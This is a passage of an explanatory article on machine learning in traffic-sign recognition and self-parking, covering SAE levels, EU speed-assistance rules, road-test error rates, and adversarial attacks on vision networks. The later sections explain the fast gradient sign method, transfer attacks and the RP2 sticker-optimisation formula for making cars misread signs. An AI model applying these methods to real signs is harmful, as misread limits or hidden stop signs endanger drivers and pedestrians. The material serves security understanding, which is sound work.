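# Machine Learning in Traffic-Sign Recognition and Self-Parking, and the Security of Both

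## What the two features do and how a neural network can be fooled

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) finds and identifies road signs in camera images, then shows the result to the driver or passes it to the car's controls. Automated parking finds a parking space and steers the car into or out of it, and often accelerates and brakes as well. Sign recognition is no longer limited to luxury cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer windscreen cameras for sign recognition.

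Both functions depend on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Much of perception now runs on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Someone who alters an image in the right way can make a network give a wrong answer, even though the altered image would not mislead a person. Researchers first showed this on image files and later with printed signs and stickers. It is harder to establish whether it also works on a car that anyone can buy, because the network is only one part of that car.

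### One drive, two features

A well-equipped Kia, one of the brands on Wang and colleagues' list, has a camera behind the windscreen that repeatedly photographs the road ahead. As the car approaches a 30 km/h sign on a residential street, the sign becomes large enough in the picture for the software to detect, and a "30" appears on the dashboard. Many cars only display the number and leave the driver to decide whether to slow down. Other cars react to the sign on their own, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example.

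When a parking space is narrow, the driver can get out first and park the car from outside by holding down a button. According to Kia's manual, the car then controls the steering, speed and gear changes, and stops as soon as the driver releases the button. Once parked, it shifts into P and applies the parking brake.

### From the sensor to the steering wheel

Both features use the same chain of steps. The first step in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) is sensing. Cameras record images, and ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers measure the distance to nearby obstacles from the echo of a sound pulse. Some cars add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then filters the raw data, aligns the sensors' readings in time and corrects for each sensor's position on the car. Next, perception turns the data into a description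 such as "speed limit 30, forty metres ahead" or "free space on the right, just under six metres long". Planning turns the description into a course of action, such as a curve to reverse along. Control turns the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

Only some of these links are learned from data. Finding a sign in an image increasingly relies on learning. Working out a distance from an echo needs none, since the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of sound. A programmer can also write the rule that puts a sign on the dashboard, and can use geometry to compute a parking path. Wang and colleagues found that cars on sale commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, which would also take only a few lines of ordinary code.

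The division between learned and hand-written parts varies from car to car. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. A single network in OpenPilot finds the lane lines and the vehicle ahead and plans the control outputs. This design leaves fewer places where a hand-written rule could catch a perception error before it reaches the steering. Most carmakers keep their code secret, so outsiders can rarely tell which parts of a particular car model are learned and which are hand-written.

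### The SAE levels

How much a perception error matters depends on whether a person is there to correct it. The usual scale for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. Its levels depend on how the person and the system divide the "dynamic driving task", which is all the real-time work of operating a car in traffic, such as steering, braking, watching the surroundings and reacting to them. The task does not include choosing the destination.

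| Level | Name | Division of the work | What it means for parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking | The driver parks |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest and supervises | The system steers into a parallel space while the driver works the pedals |
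| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the surroundings and supervises | The system makes the whole manoeuvre under the driver's eye |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives within set conditions; a person takes over on request | SAE's typical case is a motorway traffic jam, not parking |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives within set conditions and copes with its own failures; nobody needs to supervise | The car drives off by itself to find a space in a car park |
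| 5 | Full driving automation | As at Level 4, but on any road a typical driver could manage | Parking is simply the end of the trip |

The Kia in the example fits Level 2, even though nobody sits in it. The driver standing beside the car still has to watch for children and bollards, and intervenes by letting go of the button. ISO (2023), the international standards body, has a standard for partially automated parking that allows the supervising driver to sit behind the wheel or stand outside, as long as the car stays in sight. Driverless valet parking is Level 4 and has a separate standard (ISO, 2023).

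A sign reader is harder to place on the scale. SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, because they do none of the driving and do not change the driver's role. A chart in SAE Update (2022) nevertheless lists warnings under Level 0, and people commonly put inform-only sign readers there. The choice matters little, since the driver does all the driving either way. If the recognised limit goes to a cruise control that sets the speed, the sign reader becomes a component of a Level 1 feature, or of a Level 2 feature if the car also steers. Because the same camera and network can serve at several levels, SAE assigns the level to the feature in use and not to the car.

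A level describes the maker's design, not the driver's behaviour. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up Level 2 for the public as "you drive, you monitor". Under SAE's definition, a driver who looks at a phone instead is still responsible for monitoring, and the feature is still Level 2. The level alone is therefore no evidence that the driver is an effective safeguard against a misread sign or a missed obstacle, even if the carmaker relies on the driver for this.

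### How a network learns to recognise a sign

To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The simplest classifier that can learn multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This gives the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. If the two classes are, say, "80" and "30", a positive score means "80" and a negative score means "30". An S-shaped function called the sigmoid converts the score into the probability that the sign is an "80". A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

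Training means finding good weights. Somebody collects images and labels each with the right answer, $y = 1$ for one class and $y = -1$ for the other. A loss function then measures how wrong the classifier is on each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this common one:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.05 for a score of 3 on the correct side and about 3.05 for a score of 3 on the wrong side. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. After many rounds, the classifier gets most of its training images right and may get most new ones right too.

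A deep neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function between layers, which lets it represent far more complicated patterns than a single sum can. The training principle stays the same.

A car has to find signs in a whole street scene as well as classify them. An object detector does this by producing boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence value, and the software discards those with low confidence. Wang and colleagues describe two families of detectors. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and classify objects in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose promising regions and then classify them, which takes longer but has a reputation for accuracy.

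### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way: keep the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss. If $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, $x$ is the original image with its correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is the change, then the attacker looks for

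$$\max_{\delta} \; J(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Under the condition on the right, no single number in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. Without a limit like this, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture with a different one.

This version is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $y^*$, such as "80", and minimises $J(\theta, x + \delta, y^*)$ under the same limit. Yan and Yin (2025) describe both kinds of attack in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and note that the size of $\delta$ can be measured in several ways.

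For objects in the street, limiting the area of the change often makes more sense than limiting the change in brightness. The attacker then multiplies $\delta$ by a mask, a grid with 1 inside the permitted patch and 0 elsewhere, and may change the pixels inside the patch a great deal. The well-known experiment with stickers on stop signs used such a mask. An adversarial example can be in plain view, as these stickers were, as long as people do not misread it the way the network does.

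A small calculation shows why the trick works at all. Suppose a linear classifier has to tell an 80 sign from a 30 sign by looking at four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its weights are 2, −3, 1 and −1, and the constant is zero. A photograph of a 30 sign has the pixel values 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The score is

$$2(0.5) - 3(0.6) + 1(0.4) - 1(0.7) = -1.1$$

which is negative, so the classifier correctly answers "30". Now the attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.2 and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.2. The values become 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and the score becomes

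$$2(0.7) - 3(0.4) + 1(0.6) - 1(0.5) = 0.3$$

The network now outputs "80". But a change of 0.2 is a fifth of the range from black to white, so anyone would notice it.

With more pixels, the change to each one can be much smaller. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.02 and the clean image scores −3, which means a 95% probability for "30". If the attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.02 × 30,000 = 6, to +3, and the classifier now gives "80" a probability of 95%. A shift of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.035 (assuming all weights are the same size).

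These figures are invented, but the rule behind them comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. The score can grow by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted change per pixel, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. $\epsilon$ stays the same even as $n$ rises into the thousands. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. A shift of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

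Deep networks are not linear, and some researchers had blamed their vulnerability on exactly that. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. Designers build modern networks to behave in a nearly linear way because such networks are easier to train, and the small shifts therefore add up much as they do in the simple sum. As a test they used a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

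$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, classified a sample picture, and the alteration was invisible to people. Such a simple method should fail if the network's response were highly curved. Its success is decent evidence that near-linearity makes networks easy to fool, though it does not show that near-linearity is the only cause.

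Designed changes can also disrupt driving software far more than random ones, though not on every task. Chen and colleagues altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the vehicle ahead, and measured how far OpenPilot's distance estimate moved. For vehicles within 20 metres, the average error was 0.30 metres with random noise, 18.34 metres with the one-step method, and 34.45 metres with a stronger method that repeats the step many times. In a separate test on stop signs, a YOLO detector still found 63% of the signs under random noise and 61% under the one-step method, but 89% under the repeated method, which had caused the largest distance errors. An attack that does great damage on one task may do little on another, and random noise can sometimes do as much harm as a designed change. These attacks all changed image data directly, where the attacker controls every pixel exactly,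 which isn't possible with a physical sign outdoors.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

The recipe above uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack designed with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Researchers can easily carry one out in a laboratory on a network they have downloaded or trained themselves.

Someone attacking a car on the street has no such access. Yan and Yin describe black-box attackers who send a model many inputs and learn from its outputs, but with a car, each try could mean another drive past the sign. Attackers can instead use a black-box transfer attack, in which they design the altered image on a model they can inspect and then try it on the one they can't. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to commercial sign readers, because manufacturers keep them closed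 and nobody has found a general way to reverse-engineer them. They used this method in their own tests on cars on sale.

Adversarial examples transfer because networks that learn similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes, but they fool the second network much less often. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that failed on 89.4% of the adversarial examples made for it. When they attacked it with examples made for a second network, which they had hardened by including adversarial examples in its training, the error rate was 40.9%, a little under half the original rate. The two networks were closely related and had learned from the same digits. A free detector from the internet and the unknown network in a production car have much less in common, so a white-box success rate is better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

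Attacks also differ in purpose. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. Detection software discards any box whose confidence value is too low, so an attack can hide an object simply by pushing that value below the cutoff. Wang and colleagues associate hiding with sticker patches on a genuine sign, and appearing with posters that cover or imitate a whole sign. Altering a 30 sign so that the system reads it as "80" does both, because the system misses the true limit and reports a false one.

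Hiding an object and creating a phantom one have different consequences for the two features. If a stop sign is hidden, a car, or a driver who relies on the display, may enter a junction without stopping, while a phantom stop sign may cause sudden braking. In parking, a hidden obstacle leads to a collision, probably at low speed, but the obstacle could be a person. A phantom obstacle mostly causes the car to stop or reject the space.

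### Accidents, attacks and break-ins

Perception also fails without an attacker, such as when mud or snow covers a sign or a low sun shines into the lens. Mercedes-Benz warns owners that snowfall or heavy rain may lead the car to measure a parking space inaccurately. Engineers can estimate how often these accidental failures happen by driving enough kilometres in bad weather. That method does not work for attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which the network fails, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such inputs are unlikely to occur naturally.

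An accident and an attack can have the same physical cause. Gupta and Passerone mention an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier classified it as an 80 km/h sign. This was an attack because someone chose the angle, whereas the same glare off a shop window would have been an accident.

Attacks on perception leave the car's software unchanged and alter only what is in front of the sensors. An intruder who can change the program, or intercept messages between its parts, does not need to fool the camera. Gupta and Passerone also distinguish attacks on the input from attacks on the training data and on the model itself. Passwords, encryption and secure updates protect against intruders but not against a sticker, and they are a separate subject.

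## Reading speed limits by law: intelligent speed assistance in Europe

In the United States, carmakers fit sign recognition by choice. Wang and colleagues found evidence of it for 13 brands, which sold about 10.7 million vehicles there in 2023, though not all of those vehicles have it. European Union law requires every new car to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it.

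The EU also sets a minimum accuracy that each system must reach on public roads, and independent testers have since measured how often cars get the limit wrong. These error rates matter for security because nobody can judge how much harm an altered sign does without knowing how often the same car misreads ordinary ones.

### What a new car must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes ISA compulsory for new cars, vans, buses and lorries. Authorities have had to refuse approval to new models without it since 6 July 2022, and registration to any new vehicle without it, whatever the age of its model, since 7 July 2024. Owners of cars already on the road do not have to install it.

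The same regulation requires that drivers be able to switch ISA off and to exceed the speed limit it indicates. The system turns back on every time the driver starts the car.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) gives the technical details. Every system must show the speed limit at least while the car is exceeding it. The carmaker can also choose among three kinds of warning or fit a speed control instead.

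| Option | What the driver notices | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Light and sound | The display flashes, then a tone or voice follows | The sound comes after 6 seconds if the car is just over the limit and after 3 seconds if it is 30% over; it lasts 5 seconds at most |
| Light and pedal | The display flashes, then the accelerator vibrates or pushes back | Same delays; the pedal feedback lasts 12 seconds at most |
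| Pedal alone | The accelerator pushes back | Within 1.5 seconds, for 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control | The car reduces its power and, in cars and vans, may also brake | Within 1.5 seconds; deceleration of at most 3 m/s² |

A driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers are not allowed to require pressing the pedal all the way down, except as an optional, stricter setting.

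Under these rules, a driver is more likely to notice a limit that the system reads too low than one it reads too high. If the system takes an 80 sign for a 30, the driver gets a warning or feels the car lose power. At the maximum permitted deceleration, a car with speed control would slow from 80 to 30 km/h in a little under five seconds unless the driver overrode it. If the system takes a 30 sign for an 80, it gives no warning and does not reduce power, so a driver who relies on it may pass a school at 50 km/h.

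A driver who exceeds the speed limit because the car displayed the wrong one is still legally at fault. The European Commission requires the owner's manual to explain that the actual limit applies whatever the car displays, and that the driver is responsible for observing it.

### One sign, from the camera to the dashboard

Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h on a country road approaches a temporary 50 km/h sign at the start of roadworks. The camera typically sits near the inside mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*). Assume it takes 30 pictures a second, each 1,920 pixels wide, and covers an angle of 60 degrees. A sign 60 cm across then fills about 17 pixels at a distance of 60 metres and 50 pixels at 20 metres. The car travels those 40 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the software gets about 54 pictures of the sign.

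The detector draws a box around the sign and classifies it in each picture separately. In some designs, a second network receives only the contents of the box and reads the exact number. The early pictures are the hardest to read because a 3 and an 8 look similar when each is only a few pixels wide.

Tracking software then links the boxes from successive pictures and treats them as one sign, so it can combine many uncertain readings into a better one. If errors in different pictures were independent, a network that reads the number correctly in 80% of single pictures would be right 94% of the time when the software takes the majority of five. In practice, glare, dirt or a sticker stays on the sign from one picture to the next, so the network tends to repeat its mistake and voting helps less than this.

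According to Wang and colleagues, tracking typically holds a result for less than three seconds, so it is separate from the longer-lasting sign memory common in cars on sale.

A speed limit may depend on more than the number on the sign. A supplementary plate under the sign can restrict the limit to lorries, certain hours or wet roads, and an arrow can restrict it to one lane. The software has to find the plate, read it, and compare it with a clock, a rain sensor or the car's position. The Commission does not require much of this. If a plate makes a sign ambiguous, the testers normally leave that sign out of the score. Where a national limit depends on the weather, as on French motorways, the system may assume the most common condition.

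Many signs that set a speed limit carry no number. The Commission's catalogue of road signs lists how an ISA system should interpret them in each country. For a passenger car, the sign for the start of a motorway means 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. The sign at the edge of a Belgian town means 50, but a system that can detect its region may use 30 where that is the rule. With the wrong country setting, a car would still display the wrong limit even if its network classified every sign correctly.

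The last step is to display the speed limit and, in cars with speed control, to apply it. For a sign with a number, the limit must appear no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. At 80 km/h, a car could be 44 metres into a roadworks zone by then.

### When the camera and the map disagree

Most of the remaining difficulty is in comparing the sign with the map. A car with satellite positioning can look up the stored limit for the road it is on, even in fog, behind a lorry, or where the sign has been knocked over, but the map can't include roadworks that began yesterday. The regulation allows systems to use sign observation, map data or both. The Commission prefers combining an optical sensor, satellite positioning and digital maps, and calls this the most reliable option.

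The regulation does not prescribe which source should take priority when they conflict, but the approval tests narrow the choice. A testing body selects at least three different numerical signs, whose positions must not be in the car's map at the start of the test. The Commission says this is to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks. A car that always used its map's limit would fail unless it received the new limit in some other way, such as from other vehicles.

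Always preferring the camera would cause a different problem. On a motorway, the camera also records the 50 sign on the exit road, which the car should ignore if the driver stays on the motorway.

A sensible system therefore weighs the two sources by how often each is wrong. Suppose the map gives 80 and the camera software reports 50. Assume that 3% of such map entries are out of date and the true limit is now 50, that the software reports a real 50 correctly 95% of the time, and that it reports a false 50 at 1% of the places where 80 still applies. The probability that the limit really is 50 is then

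$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.95}{0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.97 \times 0.01} \approx 0.75$$

The car should use the camera's reading. False reports are more common near a motorway exit because of the signs on the exit road. If the rate there is 10% instead of 1%, the probability falls to 23%, and the car should use the map's limit. These figures are invented. A carmaker may well use a few fixed rules instead of a formula, but any workable rules have to make a similar trade-off.

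This calculation fails under attack, because the 1% covers only accidental errors. If somebody makes the camera read a 30 sign as an 80, a system that favours the camera over the map in the first example would do so here too. The map would help only if the designer had made the system stricter about accepting camera readings, for example by requiring stronger evidence to raise a limit than to lower it. Temporary signs have no map entry to contradict a false reading or replace a missed one.

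A car's map can also become less reliable as the car ages. Carmakers have to keep ISA reliable for at least 14 years after they build the vehicle. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, but may charge a reasonable fee afterwards. Some owners presumably won't pay, so their maps will contain more outdated entries, and a system that still relies on the map as much as before will make more mistakes.

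The Commission also requires the car to signal to the driver when no limit is available because a sign is missing, hidden or ambiguous. If the car displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. The question mark does not excuse a conflict between the map and a clear sign.

### From hand-made features to learned ones

Engineers built sign readers long before deep networks became practical. In those, a programmer decided what the software should look for. The software might search for red pixels, test whether they formed a ring, and count how many edges ran in each direction inside it. A fairly simple classifier compared these counts with those of known signs. This worked on clean signs in good light, but each faded sign or odd shadow could require another rule.

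A 2011 competition did much to settle the argument in favour of learning. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum assembled the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, and invited others to classify them. A group of convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from the pixels, won by classifying about 99.5% of the images correctly. People averaged about 98.8% on the same test, and the better entries using hand-made edge features reached about 96%.

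The benchmark measured only one step of the process described above, so such a result did not show that sign recognition was solved. The organisers had cut out each sign beforehand, so the networks never had to find one in a street scene. Every image contained a sign, which meant no network could lose points for reporting a limit sticker on the back of a lorry. All the signs were German, and the benchmark did not test whether a sign applied to the lane the car was in. The road tests of 2026 show how much can go wrong in the other steps.

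### The 400-kilometre approval drive

For approval in the EU, a system has to complete a drive of 400 km on public roads. Testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. Urban roads, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

$$TP_D = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

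where $d_{\text{total}}$ is the distance that counts towards the test and $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the part of it on which the system had the right limit. The system needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road.

Because the score counts kilometres, a mistake over a short stretch barely lowers it. A car that misses the sign for a 100-metre work zone loses 0.025 percentage points on a 400 km drive, even though workers may be standing in that zone. Long stretches of motorway with an unchanged limit raise the score a great deal, although the system has almost nothing to do there.

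The testers also exclude some of the hardest signs, including those partly covered by leaves or parked vehicles, those that are twisted, and those that would confuse a driver new to the road. The carmaker can still ask for credit if the system reads them correctly. Excluding these signs is a reasonable way to avoid blaming a car for a badly placed sign, but it raises the score above the accuracy a driver will experience.

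Two of the exceptions are relevant to attacks. The accuracy requirements apply to signs without significant damage, and the Commission's examples of damage include vandalism, so a sign altered with stickers falls outside the test conditions. Testers may also disregard a false detection if a sign that did not apply was displayed in a very lifelike way, so a convincing fake may not count against the carmaker. A pass is therefore evidence of how a system handles ordinary, intact signs, but not altered ones. Protection against cyberattacks is approved separately.

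Under the Commission's rules, if a system relies on machine learning, testers must let the carmaker drive the car for more than the usual 100 km before the test, but never on the test route. The ban makes sense because a system could otherwise adapt to the route in advance, and its score would then be a poor measure of how it performs on unfamiliar roads.

### How often cars get it wrong

In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers, road-tested an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The testers calculated the share of the distance for which each car displayed the correct limit, as in the EU test. They also recorded whether the car displayed the correct limit each time the limit changed.

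| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's 90% accuracy requirement, which is measured by distance. Yet the MG showed the wrong limit at about one in four speed-limit changes, and even the BMW did so at about one in ten. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays do not explain these figures.

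The gap between the two columns mostly reflects how long mistakes last. If every wrong stretch begins at a change of limit, its average length, as a fraction of the average distance between changes, is the error rate by distance divided by the error rate at changes. This is 8.7 divided by 25.7, or about a third, for the MG, about a sixth for the BMW, and about a ninth for the Tesla. The Tesla made more mistakes than the BMW, but they lasted for a smaller fraction of the average distance between changes.

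The mistakes also differed in size. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. He said the Tesla also had trouble in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. The LED problem may come from flicker. These signs switch on and off faster than people can notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch them partly dark. The Commission's catalogue specifies a refresh rate of at least 1,000 Hz for this reason, but older signs may not meet it.

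Several times, the cars displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. A programmer could remove these errors with a list of valid limits, so they suggest that at least some carmakers display the recognition software's output with very little checking.

The sample was only three cars, and Autocar reports that Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. Thatcham also used its own routes, and it supports stricter standards. Still, the distance scores are close to or well above what the EU test requires, so the drive does not seem unfairly difficult. The scores are low only when the testers count changes in the speed limit, and drivers most need the information at those changes.

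### What Euro NCAP asks for

Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe with stars, has gone further than the law. Its ratings are voluntary, but buyers look at them and carmakers advertise them. Its earlier test included a 60-mile road drive and some track checks, according to Autocar. In that test, Euro NCAP rated the speed assistance "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating covers the i5.

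In 2025, speed-limit detection also counted towards the assisted-driving grades in Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*. It was only one part of a combined score, so buyers could not tell from the grade how often a car misreads the limit.

The draft rules in Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2024) added a score for accuracy at changes of speed limit to the one for accuracy by distance. A car would earn two points for more than 80% accuracy by distance and two more for over 80% at changes. The test drive was provisionally 2,000 km, in several countries, by day and by night. Cars could also earn points for handling local hazards and more complicated limits, and for keeping the system up to date. Euro NCAP has since replaced the draft with version 1.1, dated October 2025. Autocar puts the new road drive at around 1,200 miles in at least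 three countries, close to the draft's distance.

If Thatcham's results carried over to such a drive, the BMW and the Tesla would pass both of the draft's thresholds, and the MG would miss the one for changes. Al-Ani would set the minimum at 90% of changes, which only the BMW reached, and barely. A 90% minimum allows half as many mistakes as an 80% minimum, which is a considerable difference for a driver.

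By 7 July 2027, the Commission must report on the accuracy and error rate of ISA under real driving conditions, and it can propose changes to the law, including the EU's test for ISA.

### Wrong readings per 100 kilometres

Percentages are hard to picture from behind the wheel. If $n$ is the number of signs that change the limit on 100 km of road and $e$ is the error rate at each of them, the expected number of wrong readings is $n \times e$. Suppose there is one such sign every 2 km, a plausible figure for a route through villages and open country, so that $n = 50$. For the MG this gives

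$$50 \times 0.257 \approx 13$$

wrong readings per 100 km. The Tesla comes to about 9 and the BMW to about 5. On a motorway with only 10 changes of limit in 100 km, the MG would make between two and three mistakes and the BMW about one.

The distance scores show how long each mistake lasts. With 8.7 km out of 100 wrong and 13 mistakes, the MG displays a wrong limit for an average of nearly 700 metres, or about half a minute at 80 km/h. For the Tesla it is roughly 230 metres, which takes ten seconds. (This again assumes that all wrong stretches begin at a change.)

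The winner of the 2011 benchmark classified 99.5% of its cropped images correctly. A system that got the same share of speed-limit changes right would make one mistake every 400 km. The measured error rates are roughly 20 to 50 times as high. They include errors caused by outdated maps and signs for other lanes as well as misread numbers, so they do not show that today's networks classify signs worse than those of 2011.

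The system already makes so many errors that one more wrong speed limit would hardly surprise drivers. Drivers who distrust the display are less likely to follow a false limit, which makes an attack less dangerous. But they are also unlikely to report the false limit, and a carmaker would have trouble telling it apart from thousands of accidental misreadings. Drivers who switch the system off avoid the problem altogether, and Al-Ani says people are doing this because the system isn't good enough.

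Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2025) defines an "intelligent" adaptive cruise control as one that takes its set speed from the speed-limit function, with or without the driver's confirmation. Where the driver does not have to confirm, a misread limit changes the car's speed before anyone has questioned it. Thatcham warns that implausible readings could cause harsh braking or sudden acceleration in such cars. Checking readings against a list of valid limits would reject 100 mph in Britain, but it would not catch a 30 km/h sign misread as 80 on a continental road, because 80 is an ordinary limit there.

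## Altered signs: stickers, tape and projected images

An attacker who wants a car to read a speed limit of 30 as 80 has to alter the sign or its surroundings, because the image file exists only inside the car. Printing an altered picture is easy, but a camera in a moving car photographs the print from a new distance and angle in every frame, so a change that fools the network in one frame may do nothing in the next. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed change could work despite these differences between frames.

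### The objection from distance and angle

Earlier experiments had shown that a printed adversarial picture can fool a classifier through a phone camera. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that such experiments ignored the changing view from a moving car. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that the one-stage detector YOLO would fail to detect the signs. The attack worked very well on the image files. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a full-size American stop sign.

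At the shorter distance, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the attack that repeats the gradient step many times. At the longer distance, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

The likely reason is that a camera blurs fine patterns. The 60 cm sign in the roadworks example is 17 pixels wide at 60 metres, so each pixel covers about 3.5 cm of the sign. Any pattern finer than that merges into a single colour before the image reaches the network.

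However, Lu and colleagues also found that a coarser pattern, made for a sign classifier instead of a detector, did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. They concluded that an alteration works best at one distance and weakens at others, so an approaching car would classify most frames correctly. They did not claim to have proved that a more robust pattern was impossible. The YOLO detector they used was also a poor substitute for a car's detector, since it missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres.

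### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made the changing view part of the attack. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for a single set of stickers that works across many different photographs of the same sign. It minimises

$$\lambda \, \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\; y^*\big)$$

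over all possible changes $\delta$. As before, $J$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ is the network and $y^*$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, here a speed limit.

The mask $M_x$ confines the change to the stickers, because an attacker in the street can't control the background. The first term of the formula penalises large changes inside the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers shaped the mask like graffiti so that people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism. The position of the stickers also affected how well they worked, so the team first computed which parts of the sign the network was most sensitive to.

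NPS stands for non-printability score. A computer can calculate a colour that no printer can reproduce, and the attack may then fail on paper. The score is

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

where $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the stickers and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. If a sticker colour matches a printable one exactly, one factor in its product is zero, and the colour adds nothing to the score. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while pure black adds nothing, so the search moves towards black and white.

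The last term deals with the objection about distance. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a collection of pictures $X^V$. The team photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different light, then added copies cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. $T_i$ fits the stickers to each picture, so they tilt if the sign appears tilted.

Averaging changes which pattern wins. Imagine one pattern that gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% at 5 metres but only 2% at 20 metres. With a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability, its losses are about 0.1 and 3.9, which average 2.0. Another pattern reaches only 45% at either distance, for a loss of 0.8 at both. The search prefers the second pattern, and 45% may be enough to fool the network if the remaining probability is spread over many other signs. (These figures are invented.)

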